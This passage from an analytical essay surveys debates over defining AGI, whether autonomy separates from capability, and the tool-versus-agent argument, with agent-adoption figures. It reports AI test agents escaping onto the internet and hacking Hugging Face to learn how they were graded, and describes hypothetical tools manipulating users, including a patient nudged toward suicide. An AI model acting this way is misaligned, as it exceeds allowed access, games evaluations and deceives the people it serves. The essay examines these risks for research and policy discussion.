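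Nobody has yet reported a working Scientist AI. Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 with $40 million to develop the idea, and Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* still described the system as under construction in November 2026. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes experiments to test the assumptions but doesn't report results from them. LawZero has run experiments on existing models. In one listed among its research, language models could often identify the sentence on which researchers had disturbed their internal activity. This may matter for safety, but the experiment didn't test whether an AI can be highly capable without having goals.

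### Whether the dimensions separate in practice

Autonomy, generality and performance may rise together in real systems, even though they are easy to separate conceptually. An agent needs planning, memory and error correction to fix the shop's bug on its own, and the same skills help a model write a long proof or analyse a contract. Training that improves these skills is therefore likely to raise generality, performance and the amount of autonomy a sensible user would allow.

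The schemes contain signs that these dimensions overlap. ExxonMobil's capability levels rise through reasoning, planning, coordinating tools and adapting to events, the same abilities a system needs to act alone. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest measuring goal complexity by the length of the tasks an AI can complete, compared with the effort people need, but researchers use much the same measure for performance. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy levels also depend partly on how capable the system is.

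The four profiles also can't settle the matter. In several of the pairs, the more autonomous system is the less general one, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel chose the systems to illustrate different kinds of agent. We can learn little about how general models develop from a game program and a car. Since Claude 3.5, the leading general models have improved at mathematics, coding and long unsupervised work over the same period, as we would expect if the objection were right.

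This weakens some versions of the view more than others. Developers can clearly reduce a model's autonomy without reducing its knowledge, so the step from tool to agent is partly a design choice, even if competition later pushes companies to take it. It is much less clear that they can increase a model's general ability without also increasing how much it could do alone if allowed.

Bengio and colleagues accept that a capable AI may need to search, run programs and gather data. Their design would leave these tasks to separate code that people can inspect, much like a harness, while the predictor only predicts. Any learned part that chose which tools to use would be rewarded only for making answers more accurate, never for its effects on the world. This might keep goals out of the predictor, but the whole system would still have the abilities of an agent. Bengio and colleagues had already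 warned in 2025 that a user could repeatedly ask a Scientist AI what an agent would do next and have other software carry out the answers.

Existing tests make it hard to find out how independent autonomy is of ability. Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation", in which an agent attempts a set of tasks alone and then with more and more help, until it reaches a chosen score. Its autonomy level depends on the least help it needs to reach that score. A better model would need less help and so get a higher level, even if its developer had designed it to ask permission at every step. The test therefore measures how much autonomy an agent can handle, which is an ability, more than how much its designers have given it.

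A better test of the design claim would run the same model with several harnesses and permissions, and measure separately how often it consults a person, how many kinds of task it can do and how well it does them. If consultation varied widely while the other two measures barely changed, autonomy would be separable in the sense Feng and colleagues intend.

To test the stronger claim, researchers would need many general models, not a few chosen for variety. They could give models with similar scores on broad tests of knowledge and reasoning the same harness and compare the longest jobs each could finish unaided. Large differences would suggest that working unaided depends on something besides general ability. If the broad scores predicted the length of those jobs almost perfectly, a separate dimension for the ability to work unaided would add little.

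A working Scientist AI would allow a more direct test, provided it matched the leading models at scientific questions. Researchers could put it in an ordinary agent harness in a sealed environment and give it long tasks. If it did badly, that would be good evidence that a system can have general ability without the capacity for autonomous action. If it did well, it might still have no goals of its own, but its users could turn it into an agent whenever they liked.

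## The view that the terms mislead

Someone could accept that autonomy, generality and performance vary separately and still use "AGI" as shorthand for a system that rates highly on all three. Other critics want people to drop the term, or at least stop planning around it, though their reasons differ.

A vague word has no exact boundary. Nobody can say at what height a person becomes tall, but people mean much the same thing by "tall". An ambiguous word has more than one meaning, so two people who arrange to meet at the bank may end up in different places. An empty word has no settled meaning. A precise term can also mislead if it raises false expectations, as "Friday the thirteenth" does when people expect bad luck on that date.

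### From far away and close up

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued in 2026 that AGI used to be a helpful term and no longer is. She calls it a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas with no single central meaning. When the term caught on in the early 2000s, each AI system did one thing, such as reading zip codes or filtering spam. All the ideas in the cloud were far off in roughly the same direction, so it hardly mattered which one a speaker meant.

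The definitions she lists include the one in OpenAI's charter and another from OpenAI, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Google DeepMind's definition is AI that is at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks, while Demis Hassabis requires all the cognitive capabilities people have. François Chollet, who designed a well-known test of abstract reasoning, requires a system to learn new skills efficiently outside its training data. Pennachin and Goertzel wanted a program with its own thoughts, worries and feelings.

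AI's abilities are jagged, meaning that it is far above people at some tasks and below them at others. If it had improved evenly, one system might have met all of these definitions of AGI at about the same time. Instead, a model could match people at most cognitive tasks and still be slow to learn anything new, which would satisfy DeepMind's definition and fail Chollet's. Toner thinks this problem began as early as 2022 with ChatGPT, which was more general than any earlier AI but below human level at most things. Since 2025, serious people have said that AGI is here, while others put it a decade or more away.

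The complaint that "AGI" is "fuzzy" is mainly about ambiguity rather than vagueness. Toner imagines three people who all use the term. One means OpenAI's o3 model with tools, another means AI that could run civilisation without people, and the third means a conscious machine that works like a brain. Making each definition more precise would not help them, because they are talking about different things. Toner accepts that fuzzy concepts such as love and justice can be useful, and she thinks "superintelligence" still works as a rough direction because it is further away. But she would like people who predict an upheaval to name the specific development they expect to cause it.

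One reply is that a term can name a real destination even if it becomes more ambiguous as we get closer. A driver leaving New York can say she is going to the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco, and everyone will understand. The name becomes too imprecise to guide her only when she has nearly arrived and has to choose between San Francisco, Oakland and San Jose.

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) uses almost the same image to support Toner. Explorers sailing to Hawaii need only one name for the islands until they get close, and then they need a name for each island. So both sides agree that the region exists and that people now need more exact directions.

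They could still disagree about how far apart the definitions of AGI are, and so about whether meeting one is nearly as good as meeting another. ChatGPT met the loosest definition in 2022, and in late 2026 DeepMind's founders still thought the stricter ones had not been met, so the gap is at least four years. That is short compared with the two decades or so that people have been working towards AGI, but long for a government that has to decide when a law should take effect.

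### AGI as a research goal

While Toner worries mostly about conversations, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) worry about what researchers choose to work on. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, they name six "traps" that they think exist throughout AI research and get worse when AGI is the aim.

Two of the traps come from the ambiguity of the goal. In the "illusion of consensus", people share a word and assume they share an aim. "Generality debt" builds up when researchers call a system general to put off deciding what it is for. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues count eight notions of generality in machine learning, including the variety of tasks a system does, the variety of data it handles, and its success on tasks that were not in its training. A system can improve on one of these without improving on the others. A product is also hard to test under normal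 operating conditions if its maker says it works in any environment.

A third trap is "supercharging bad science". Researchers who have not said exactly what they are testing can interpret almost any good result as progress towards AGI. They can also name a model's ability after a human faculty without checking that the name fits. In one case, researchers described a model's ability to link objects with their visual context as evidence of "imagination".

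The remaining traps concern who sets the goals and why. "Presuming value-neutrality" means assuming that deciding which abilities count as intelligence is a purely technical matter. In a "goal lottery", people pursue goals because of luck or money. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give the example of chasing top scores on popular tests, which brings a researcher prestige whether or not the scores mean much in use. "Normalized exclusion" means leaving out the communities that AI affects, experts from other disciplines, and universities that cannot afford the computing. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would like AI researchers to pursue a larger number of goals, make them more specific, and include more kinds of people in choosing them.

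Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubt that a better definition is all the field needs. They think a single unifying goal conflicts with having many goals, and that words like "intelligence" and "general" will attract hype however carefully researchers define them. But they credit Morris and colleagues, who devised DeepMind's levels, with bringing disagreements into the open, and they admit they can't rule out that such efforts will succeed.

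The first answer is convincing if AGI is meant to guide the whole field. It is a much weaker objection to one laboratory adopting AGI as its own goal, since a field with many goals should have room for that one. The second answer is a claim about how people react to words, so it needs evidence. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give many examples of poor research, but they do not test whether work aimed at AGI is worse than other work. If the field wants a common goal, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings", which is surely vaguer than AGI.

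Pursuing generality has also been useful. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor describe a "ladder of generality" in computing, where each rung reduces the work needed to make a computer do something new. Machine learning let programmers supply examples instead of writing out the logic, and language models then made it fairly trivial to build a translation app. Researchers made these advances without agreeing on an end point. This history supports research toward greater generality, but it does not show that the field needs AGI as a goal.

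The definitions that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues collect show that AGI has too many meanings, which is a reason to say which one you are using. Those definitions don't support the stronger claim, which the paper quotes from another scholar, that AGI is "a meaningless concept".

### Milestones that might change little

In *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI Snake Oil in May 2025, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a company's announcement of AGI would have no implications for businesses, policymakers or safety. This objection would apply even if everyone agreed on a definition. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose explosion left no doubt that the Manhattan Project had succeeded and quickly affected the war and world politics. They expect AGI to be neither obvious nor quick in its effects.

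Part of the problem is that people care about AGI because of its effects but have to define it by the system itself. A definition based on effects, such as outperforming people at most economically valuable work, describes the state of the world as much as the AI. Whether an AI can outperform a medical researcher, for example, depends partly on whether society lets it run experiments on patients. A definition based on humanlike understanding is hard to test because nobody can observe understanding directly. Definitions based on test scores are easy to check, but developers can raise the scores without making the system more useful. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that people could identify AGI only after seeing its effects.

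They expect the effects to be slow because somebody must turn a new AI method into a product, customers must adopt it, and organisations must change how they work. Electricity barely showed up in productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines. Progress is slower still where mistakes can do serious harm. AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to learn from the road because their developers could not let them crash millions of times.

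The Knight First Amendment Institute essay adds that automation can lower the economic value of the work it takes over. Suppose AI learns to do $60 worth of every $100 worth of work in an economy, and competition then cuts the price of that work by 90%. If the amount of each kind of work stays the same, the automated part is now worth $6 and the rest is still worth $40. AI would have gone from doing 60% of economically valuable work to 13% without losing any ability. This is a modest flaw in OpenAI's definition, because OpenAI could fix it by measuring value at the prices of a stated year.

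Kapoor and Narayanan also distinguish capability, which is how well a system solves the tasks people give it, from power, which is how much it can change the world. The online shop's model might be capable of refunding the double charges, but it can only do so if the shop gives it access to the payment system. They think people can keep highly capable AI as a tool by limiting its power, and that most businesses will want to.

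Kapoor and Narayanan consider "superintelligence" incoherent as people usually conceive it. They argue that human ability depends mostly on knowledge and tools, including AI, so the right comparison is between AI acting alone and people using AI. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully beat trained people at forecasting elections and other geopolitical events, where they think chance limits how well anyone can do. But a comparison with unaided people, such as Bostrom's, is still coherent even if another one matters more for policy. Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that in chess, a person working with a program can hardly do better than defer to it. How many jobs will turn out to be like chess is a factual question that we can't settle by arguing about the word.

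By 2026 the two had restated parts of the view and corrected others. In his July talk, Narayanan distinguished four things that people tend to confuse: recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build better AI), humanlike AI, economically transformative AI, and superintelligence. He argued that none implies another. He also agreed that AGI is already here in one sense, because today's models could transform the economy over the next couple of decades even if they never improved.

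Narayanan's team measured both the accuracy and the reliability of agents. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time might always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, so a company can safely give it those tasks, or it might fail unpredictably at any task, which makes it nearly useless without supervision. Over about two years of new models from three companies, accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Narayanan also estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest includes finding out what customers need and taking responsibility for what the company releases.

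Some of the talk now looks less convincing. Narayanan said that language models seemed nowhere close to the great flashes of insight in human science, and two months later OpenAI announced that its model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. He had expected AI to do best where answers are easy to check, as they are in mathematics, so the proof counts more against his remark about insight than against his framework.

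Kapoor and Narayanan made a bigger correction in September. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they wrote that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They had also paid too little attention to how uneven AI's abilities are, and so had underestimated how fast AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity. A series of incidents prompted this correction. In one, hundreds of OpenAI agents got onto the internet during a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find out how OpenAI was grading them.

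Kapoor and Narayanan's 2025 essay said that both the benefits and the risks come mainly from deployment, which is the slow part of the process. These agents did damage before OpenAI had deployed anything. Kapoor and Narayanan still see continuity in the episode, because such behaviour became public while the agents were far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they had done.

A capability can be important even if people adopt it slowly. Little happened for decades after Edison's power station opened, but electricity eventually changed almost everything about factories. Kapoor and Narayanan largely agree that AI is important, and they compare it with the Industrial Revolution. In a 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they responded to the criticism that their view is almost a tautology. They said it is worth stating because people who expect superintelligence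 find a contrary view just as obvious.

The real disagreement is over whether some capability would let AI's effects skip the slow stages. AI research is one candidate, because a laboratory can use its new model to help build the next one without waiting for customers to reorganise. Cyberattacks are another, because an attacker doesn't need the victim's permission. Kapoor and Narayanan treat both as possible exceptions. In 2025 they already wanted early warnings of recursive self-improvement. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a new research organisation that will test for it. In the organisation's first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by AI agents.

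Kapoor and Narayanan's title claim, "AGI is not a milestone", is easier to defend than the broader claim that no laboratory milestone matters. Their main argument is that people expect the wrong things of AGI, and one can accept this without expecting its effects to be slow or mild. Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio doubts that AGI will be the next big breakthrough, because AI's abilities are so uneven. He also says that AI may already have dangerous capabilities.

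### Words that raise money

In *The Myth of AGI*, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender (2025) are more suspicious of the people who use the term. They call it "a vague signifier" for technology that will somehow bring endless abundance. They think it helps executives avoid accountability while collecting private investment and public money. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, has said we don't need to worry about AI's carbon emissions because AGI will solve climate change. Hanna and Bender also argue that promises of AGI helped justify Stargate, a huge American project to build data centres, and a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI that the House of Representatives passed in 2025.

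Their best evidence that the definition changes to suit the speaker is a leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft. Unlike OpenAI's charter, the agreement defined AGI as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit. That definition is among the most precise anyone has offered, so it hardly suggests that the term is empty, but it does show a company using the term to mean one thing in public and another in private.

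According to natlikethat's *Why there is no AGI*, the companies removed the AGI clause from their deal in April 2026 and replaced it with a date in 2032. The piece also quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling AGI "not a super-useful term". The ambiguity may have become a nuisance even to people who had profited from it.

In *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, Sinha (2026) traces the problem to the name of the field. John McCarthy chose "artificial intelligence" in 1955 for a funding proposal, largely to set his project apart from cybernetics, then the leading approach to thinking machines. Marvin Minsky, who also signed the proposal, later called "intelligence" a suitcase word because people pack so many separate processes into it, such as reasoning, perception and learning.

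Sinha thinks such language misleads lawmakers by making software seem human. Saying that a chatbot "hallucinates" implies that it normally perceives the truth and has had a lapse, but it produces true and false sentences in the same way. Sinha also objects to reports of "rogue agency" after the Hugging Face incident, because such phrases can make a company's poor security look like the software's bad character. Sinha also cites President Trump's suggestion at the United Nations that month to rename advanced AI "super intelligence".

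But Sinha also explains why a loose term can be useful. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein pointed out that the things a word covers may resemble one another in overlapping ways, as members of a family do, without one feature common to them all. The legal scholar Daniel Solove has applied this idea to privacy, treating it as a cluster of distinct protections. If lawyers can work with privacy in this way, they can probably work with AI too, as long as they don't take its metaphors literally.

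We can learn from a word's history who benefits from it, but not whether the thing it names is possible. Farrell and Shalizi, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), call it a scandal that a 1990s science-fiction dream of AI racing from human level to superintelligence still shapes debate. But Good published the idea in 1965, and it would be no more or less likely if a novelist had thought of it first. The term AGI didn't begin as a sales pitch either, since Gubrud first used it in a warning about arms races.

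We can test how much a claim depends on the term "AGI" by replacing it with a description. Schmidt's promise then becomes that software able to match people at most cognitive tasks will solve climate change. This raises the question of why matching people would be enough, when people have not solved it themselves. Good's argument about machines that design better machines does not depend on the term, since he made it more than thirty years before anyone wrote of AGI.

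## Whether tools differ in kind from agents, and whether tools become agents

"Tool" and "agent" are easier to replace with descriptions than "AGI" is, because Holden Karnofsky defined both terms by the steps a program follows. Both systems work out the best action, but a tool reports it to a person and an agent carries it out. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (May 2012), Karnofsky criticised the institute for neglecting this difference, which he thought mattered a great deal for safety. He also expected AGI to be a tool by default. His critics doubted both claims, and fourteen years later we can partly check who was right.

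### The route planner and its critics

Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. It scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one, whereas an agent that made the same calculation would drive the car. A driver who dislikes the route can change a setting and get another. Karnofsky saw no reason for the program to trick her, because it has no goal that her choice could advance.

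Karnofsky argued that programmers could separate calculating from executing in nearly all modern software, and so probably in an AGI too. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* calls the tool "our default picture of how AGI will work".

Karnofsky also answered some objections in advance. To the objection that a system must act to gather data, he replied that a tool would take its data as fixed and recommend collecting more when that would help. People could stop reviewing particular steps once experience showed that the tool handled them well. Others had told him that people racing for power would build agents anyway. He didn't deny this, but he thought the remedy was security against such people, because they would be unlikely to slow down to apply a theory of safe agents.

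Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* that this description hid most of the difficulty. Even a route planner uses computational shortcuts to find a good route quickly instead of checking every one. A general planner would face vastly more possibilities, so its answer would depend on which plans its methods could easily find as well as on what the user wanted.

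Reporting the answer is also hard. Deep Blue's full reason for a chess move is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a tool recommended a DNA sequence for a protein that would cure cancer, people might have no way to verify that the protein would fold as predicted. Designers could tell the system to prefer plans that people understand or like, but it would then be choosing its words for their effect. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system tells the patient that death is certain, because it predicts that this will drive the patient to suicide, which would end the disease at no cost.

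Stuart Armstrong developed the point in *Tools versus agents*. A plan powerful enough to matter might consist of many small steps, such as funding one laboratory and emailing one politician, and nobody could judge it without the system's summary. If the system rates summaries by whether people will later approve of them, a plan that changes people's minds could score very well. A commenter replied that a tool in Karnofsky's sense does not optimize for approval and only reports which plans score highest. A tool's safety therefore depends on how it chooses what to report, so removing the "execute" step isn't enough to make it safe.

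Karnofsky returned to the argument in the comments under Yudkowsky's reply, using the example of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical design for an ideal agent. A program would compute AIXI's best policy, print it by a fixed procedure that had no goal, and answer questions about its effects. People would adjust the program until the policy looked safe, then carry it out by other means. Yudkowsky objected that AIXI predicts only its own future inputs, using an enormous mixture of programs that nobody could interpret, so the people asking the questions would have no way to look up what the policy would do to the outside world.

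### Why people might choose agents anyway

Yudkowsky also disputed that most software waits for a person before acting. A car adjusts its fuel mixture without input from the driver, and trading programs place orders in microseconds. Programmers design software to use human advice only where it is worth the trouble, and he thought it usually isn't.

Gwern turned this into a prediction that agents would displace tools. A traveller wants to arrive, and directions are only a means to that. Having a person check every step also slows the work, and the delay matters more as the AI gets faster. If an AI takes 90 minutes to do a job and a person takes 10 minutes to check it, dropping the check saves a tenth of the time. If the AI becomes ten times faster, the job and the check take 19 minutes together, and dropping the check saves more than half of that.

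People can also become the weak part of the team. In "advanced chess", a person and a program play together. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later players mostly picked from moves that programs suggested. From around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as a misclick. Gwern accepts that laws and the fear of rare disasters could slow the adoption of agents elsewhere, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

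Gwern also argues that acting makes a system better at learning and computing. A robot arm can't learn to grip from a record of random movements, because almost none of them end in a grip. It has to try a movement, see what happens and try a better one. AlphaGo learned to play like a professional by predicting human moves, and became superhuman by playing against itself. A system can also gain by choosing which examples to study, or how long to spend on a hard question. Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, given enough data to learn when acting helps, because an agent can always decline to act and so behave like a tool.

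This argument supports a weaker conclusion than Gwern draws, because many of these actions happen inside the computation. Attention, for example, lets a model give more weight to the most relevant parts of its input. The online shop's chat adviser uses it constantly but leaves all the acting to the programmer. AlphaGo's practice games also took place inside a computer. A company could train a system through trial and error and then sell it purely as an adviser. But the adviser would miss anything it could learn only by trying things on the spot, as the shop's coding agent does when it runs the tests.

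### What makes something an agent

Both sides assumed that we can tell agents from other things. Russell and Norvig's textbook defines an agent as anything that senses its environment and acts on it, which doesn't help much because it includes thermostats. *When is an action caused from within?* (2019) treats such definitions as loose and suggests a stricter one, under which an agent maintains its own borders and its actions originate inside it. A living cell could plausibly meet that standard, but a coding agent probably couldn't, since people decide what it consists of and when it runs.

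The philosopher Daniel Dennett asked when it is useful to treat something as an agent. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) explains that he distinguished predicting a system from its physics, from its design, and from its beliefs and desires, which he called the intentional stance. Someone playing against a chess program will predict its moves much better by assuming that it is trying to win than by studying its circuits. We could also say that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill, but physics already predicts that it will roll. For a thermostat, the usefulness of the intentional stance depends on who is using it. A tenant may find it useful to think that the thermostat wants the room at 20°C, while an engineer who knows the wiring doesn't need to.

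In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) looked for an experimental test of whether a system is an agent. They define agents as systems that would change their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions influenced the world differently.

Their simplest example is a mouse on slippery ice, with one square to its left and one to its right. It reaches the square it heads for 75% of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Heading right gets it the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and heading left with probability 0.3. Now suppose the experimenters put the cheese on the left 90% of the time and give the mouse enough trials to learn this. If it starts heading left, that is evidence that it was choosing its direction because of the cheese. A rock that blocks water in a pipe won't adjust when someone widens the pipe, so it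 isn't an agent.

The thermostat fails this test on its own. If an engineer alters the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still turn it on whenever the room is cold. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change, so the thermostat passes when it is considered together with its design process. Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about most systems that learn by trial and error. The finished policy fails because it is frozen, but the training process that produced it passes. They infer that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

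A language model is harder to classify. Its numbers are fixed after training, like those of the frozen policy, but it can change its behavior in response to what it reads. If the shop's programmer tells it that the command for listing customer records now deletes them, a good model will stop using that command. Kenton and colleagues classify people as agents because people adapt when told of such a change, and by that standard the model seems to be an agent too.

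The causal test doesn't divide systems where Karnofsky did, because a system that only gives advice can pass it. Kenton and colleagues discuss a proposal to make recommendation systems safer by rewarding them for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, rather than for real clicks. They show that if the user model learned from past data, the recommender could still adapt to the way its suggestions change people's opinions. It would then be influencing its readers in a goal-directed way, even though it only suggests things to read.

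The same idea applies to Karnofsky's route planner if the driver always takes the route that the program ranks last. A pure tool would still rank the best route first, but a system that chose its reports to shorten her journey would learn to put the best route last. This difference is closer to what worried Yudkowsky and Armstrong than whether the driver or the program steers the car.

### The agent loop and its boundary

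A modern agent makes it especially hard to say which thing we are testing. When the shop's programmer asks her coding agent to find out why customers are paying twice, the work goes roughly like this:

1. The harness sends the model the goal, a list of tools and a record of everything so far.
2. The model writes a request, such as one to search the code for the function that charges a card.
3. The harness compares the request with its permissions. It may run the request, refuse it or show it to the programmer for approval.
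4. If the request goes ahead, the harness runs the search and adds the result to the record.
5. The model reads the longer record and proposes its next action. It might have seen that the code repeats a payment whenever the bank is slow to respond, and so ask to run a test with a slow bank.
6. The loop repeats, and the programmer can interrupt it at any point.

In each pass through this loop, the model only turns text into more text. Karnofsky could fairly call it a tool, because it proposes an action and something else executes it. The model and the harness together are an agent. When the programmer used the same model as a chat adviser, she ran the code and pasted the error messages back in herself, so they were already going through the same loop, with her in place of the harness.

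| What we count as the system | Does it carry out actions? | Would it act differently if its actions had different effects? |
|---|---|---|
| the model, for one pass | no, it writes a request | only if its input describes the new effects |
| the model and the harness | yes | usually, once a result reveals the new effects |
| the chat adviser and the programmer | yes, because she acts | yes, if either of them notices |
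| the model and its training process | yes, in practice environments | yes, after further training |

Abel and colleagues argue that this problem is unavoidable. They start from an account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to that goal. Before applying any of these conditions, someone has to choose what counts as meeting it. The physicist Niels Bohr noted that a stick in a person's hand can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C has a goal if "set it to 20°C" counts as one. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if the rule itself must change, and we face the same choice with a language model.

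*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that agency would then belong to the observer's perspective and could not be an objective feature of a system. It proposes that genuine agency requires the highest of three classes of information processing. But a property can depend on a frame without being a matter of opinion. A passenger walking down a train has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the track, and anyone can measure either. Likewise, people who agree on a boundary and a test can find out whether a system passes.

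An analyst who draws the boundary of a system in the wrong place can miss a danger. Kenton and colleagues describe a learning system with two parts, a "critic" that estimates how good each action would be and an "actor" that uses those estimates to choose actions. An analyst who treats the actor as machinery and examines only the critic will conclude that the system isn't trying to influence the world, even though the two parts together clearly are. Anyone who splits an AI into a harmless predictor and some ordinary code, as in the Scientist AI proposal, has to examine the combination as well as the parts.

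### A change of structure or a matter of degree

*Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) compares eleven legal and policy frameworks with the technical documentation of six AI developers and argues that lawmakers have drawn the boundary in the wrong place. The EU's AI Act, for example, refers to "varying levels of autonomy", but Osmond and Jego say autonomy has no levels. They argue that a system becomes an agent when developers stop having it answer just once and instead run it in a loop with tools and no human confirmation at each step. On their account, a huge model that only writes text has no agency, while an older, smaller model that runs in a loop and can change a database has a great deal.

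They are right that a better model isn't automatically more of an agent, and that permissions and harness code deserve regulators' attention. They also point out that a law covering only the highest levels of autonomy would miss simpler agents that can already do harm. But running in a loop and acting without confirmation are separate features, since the shop's coding agent runs in a loop even if the programmer has to approve every request.

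The loop is either there or not, but the amount of confirmation can vary. If the agent takes 200 actions, she could approve all of them, only the ten that change files, or only the plan at the start. Feng and colleagues' five levels of autonomy describe choices like these. There may still be a sharp change for any single action, because she can prevent a mistake only if the harness waits for her approval. Otherwise she has to repair it afterward. A company decides separately for each kind of action when to stop requiring approval, so its overall progress looks gradual.

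Others deny that any software is an agent. Margaryan (2025) wrote *AI is not an agent* in response to the historian Yuval Harari, who had said that AI is an agent and not a tool. She holds that an agent acts with forethought and intention, monitors its own conduct and reflects on itself, and that machines currently can't do these things. She also rejects calling AI a "collaborator", because collaboration requires partners of similar standing who can bear moral responsibility.

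This is a much higher standard than computer scientists use. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) acknowledges that AI researchers' conditions for agency are significantly looser than those for people. It uses "functional agency", which requires, among other things, that a system can represent how its actions lead to outcomes. A coding agent could have functional agency and still be a tool in Margaryan's sense.

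Margaryan doesn't show that machines lack forethought, and an agent that plans a repair before starting it has at least something that works like forethought. Her argument about responsibility is stronger. If the shop's agent refunds the wrong customers, the shop has to answer for it, and calling the software an agent shouldn't change that. But her conclusion that people should stay in control is about how we ought to use AI, so it doesn't establish whether they will stay in control.

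### How far agents have spread

OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (December 2025) reported that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so advice from a chatbot was already routine by then. Figures for agents are harder to compare, and most come from companies that sell agents or advise on them.

In a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue said their organisation was scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. Agent use is much further along in programming than in other work. According to Anthropic, the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, where programmers store and share code, has more than doubled since late 2025.

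Many of these agents can do more than look things up. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) sorts 177,000 tools for AI models by whether they let a model perceive, reason or act. Most of the servers that provide these tools offer at least one that lets a model act, though people don't necessarily use every tool they can download.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at how much freedom people give agents, using data from its coding agent, Claude Code, and from customers who build on its models. Half of Claude Code's stretches of uninterrupted work lasted less than about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell slightly as many new users joined. The growth was smooth even when Anthropic released new models, which suggests that it came from people learning to trust the agent as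 well as from improvements to the agent.

New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had shifted from approving each action to watching for problems.

Among roughly a million actions by customers' agents, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering. A Claude model classified the actions, and Anthropic could not always see whether someone checked the work later.

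Claude Code used to ask for permission before each action unless a user changed the settings. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans to an automated check that lets safe actions through and blocks risky ones (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps. Users had been approving 97% of the individual requests, but they rejected 39% of plans when Claude Code showed them a plan and waited.

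Those two figures suggest that one system can be both a tool and an agent in Karnofsky's sense. When it shows its plan and waits, it is a tool, because a person decides whether to go ahead. Once she agrees, it carries out all the steps as an agent. People seem to have kept the decision about the plan, where their judgement made a difference, and given up decisions about the steps, where it rarely did.

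### Who was right

*Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* asked this question in April 2023, soon after the first general chatbots appeared. One commenter credited Karnofsky with foreseeing the chatbots but thought Gwern was winning the argument, because people were already turning them into agents as fast as they could.

The credit was fair, because chatbots became far more general than earlier AI while leaving the acting to people, showing that AI could become general without becoming an agent. Developers can also still separate advising from acting, as Karnofsky said they could. He suggested that people would drop particular reviews as a system proved reliable, and experienced Claude Code users have done something close to that.

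He was wrong about the default, at least in programming, and about how the systems would work. He imagined a program that would give people a scored list of possible actions to inspect. A language model writes its answer piece by piece and doesn't have to produce such a list. Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody could read AIXI's picture of the world largely applies to language models too.

Yudkowsky was right that software asks for advice only when the advice is worth the trouble, but his warning about plain English has held up less well. He thought an instruction to "just make suggestions" would mean little until someone turned it into mathematics, and that the mathematics would probably go wrong. A 2023 commenter recalled a story in which an AI asked to fill a cauldron goes to disastrous extremes, and observed that ChatGPT handles most requests with common sense. ChatGPT learned what people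 mean by imitating what they write. Chatbots don't refute Yudkowsky, who was mainly concerned with systems that can plan better than people, but they are evidence against the idea that any general system would misread simple requests.

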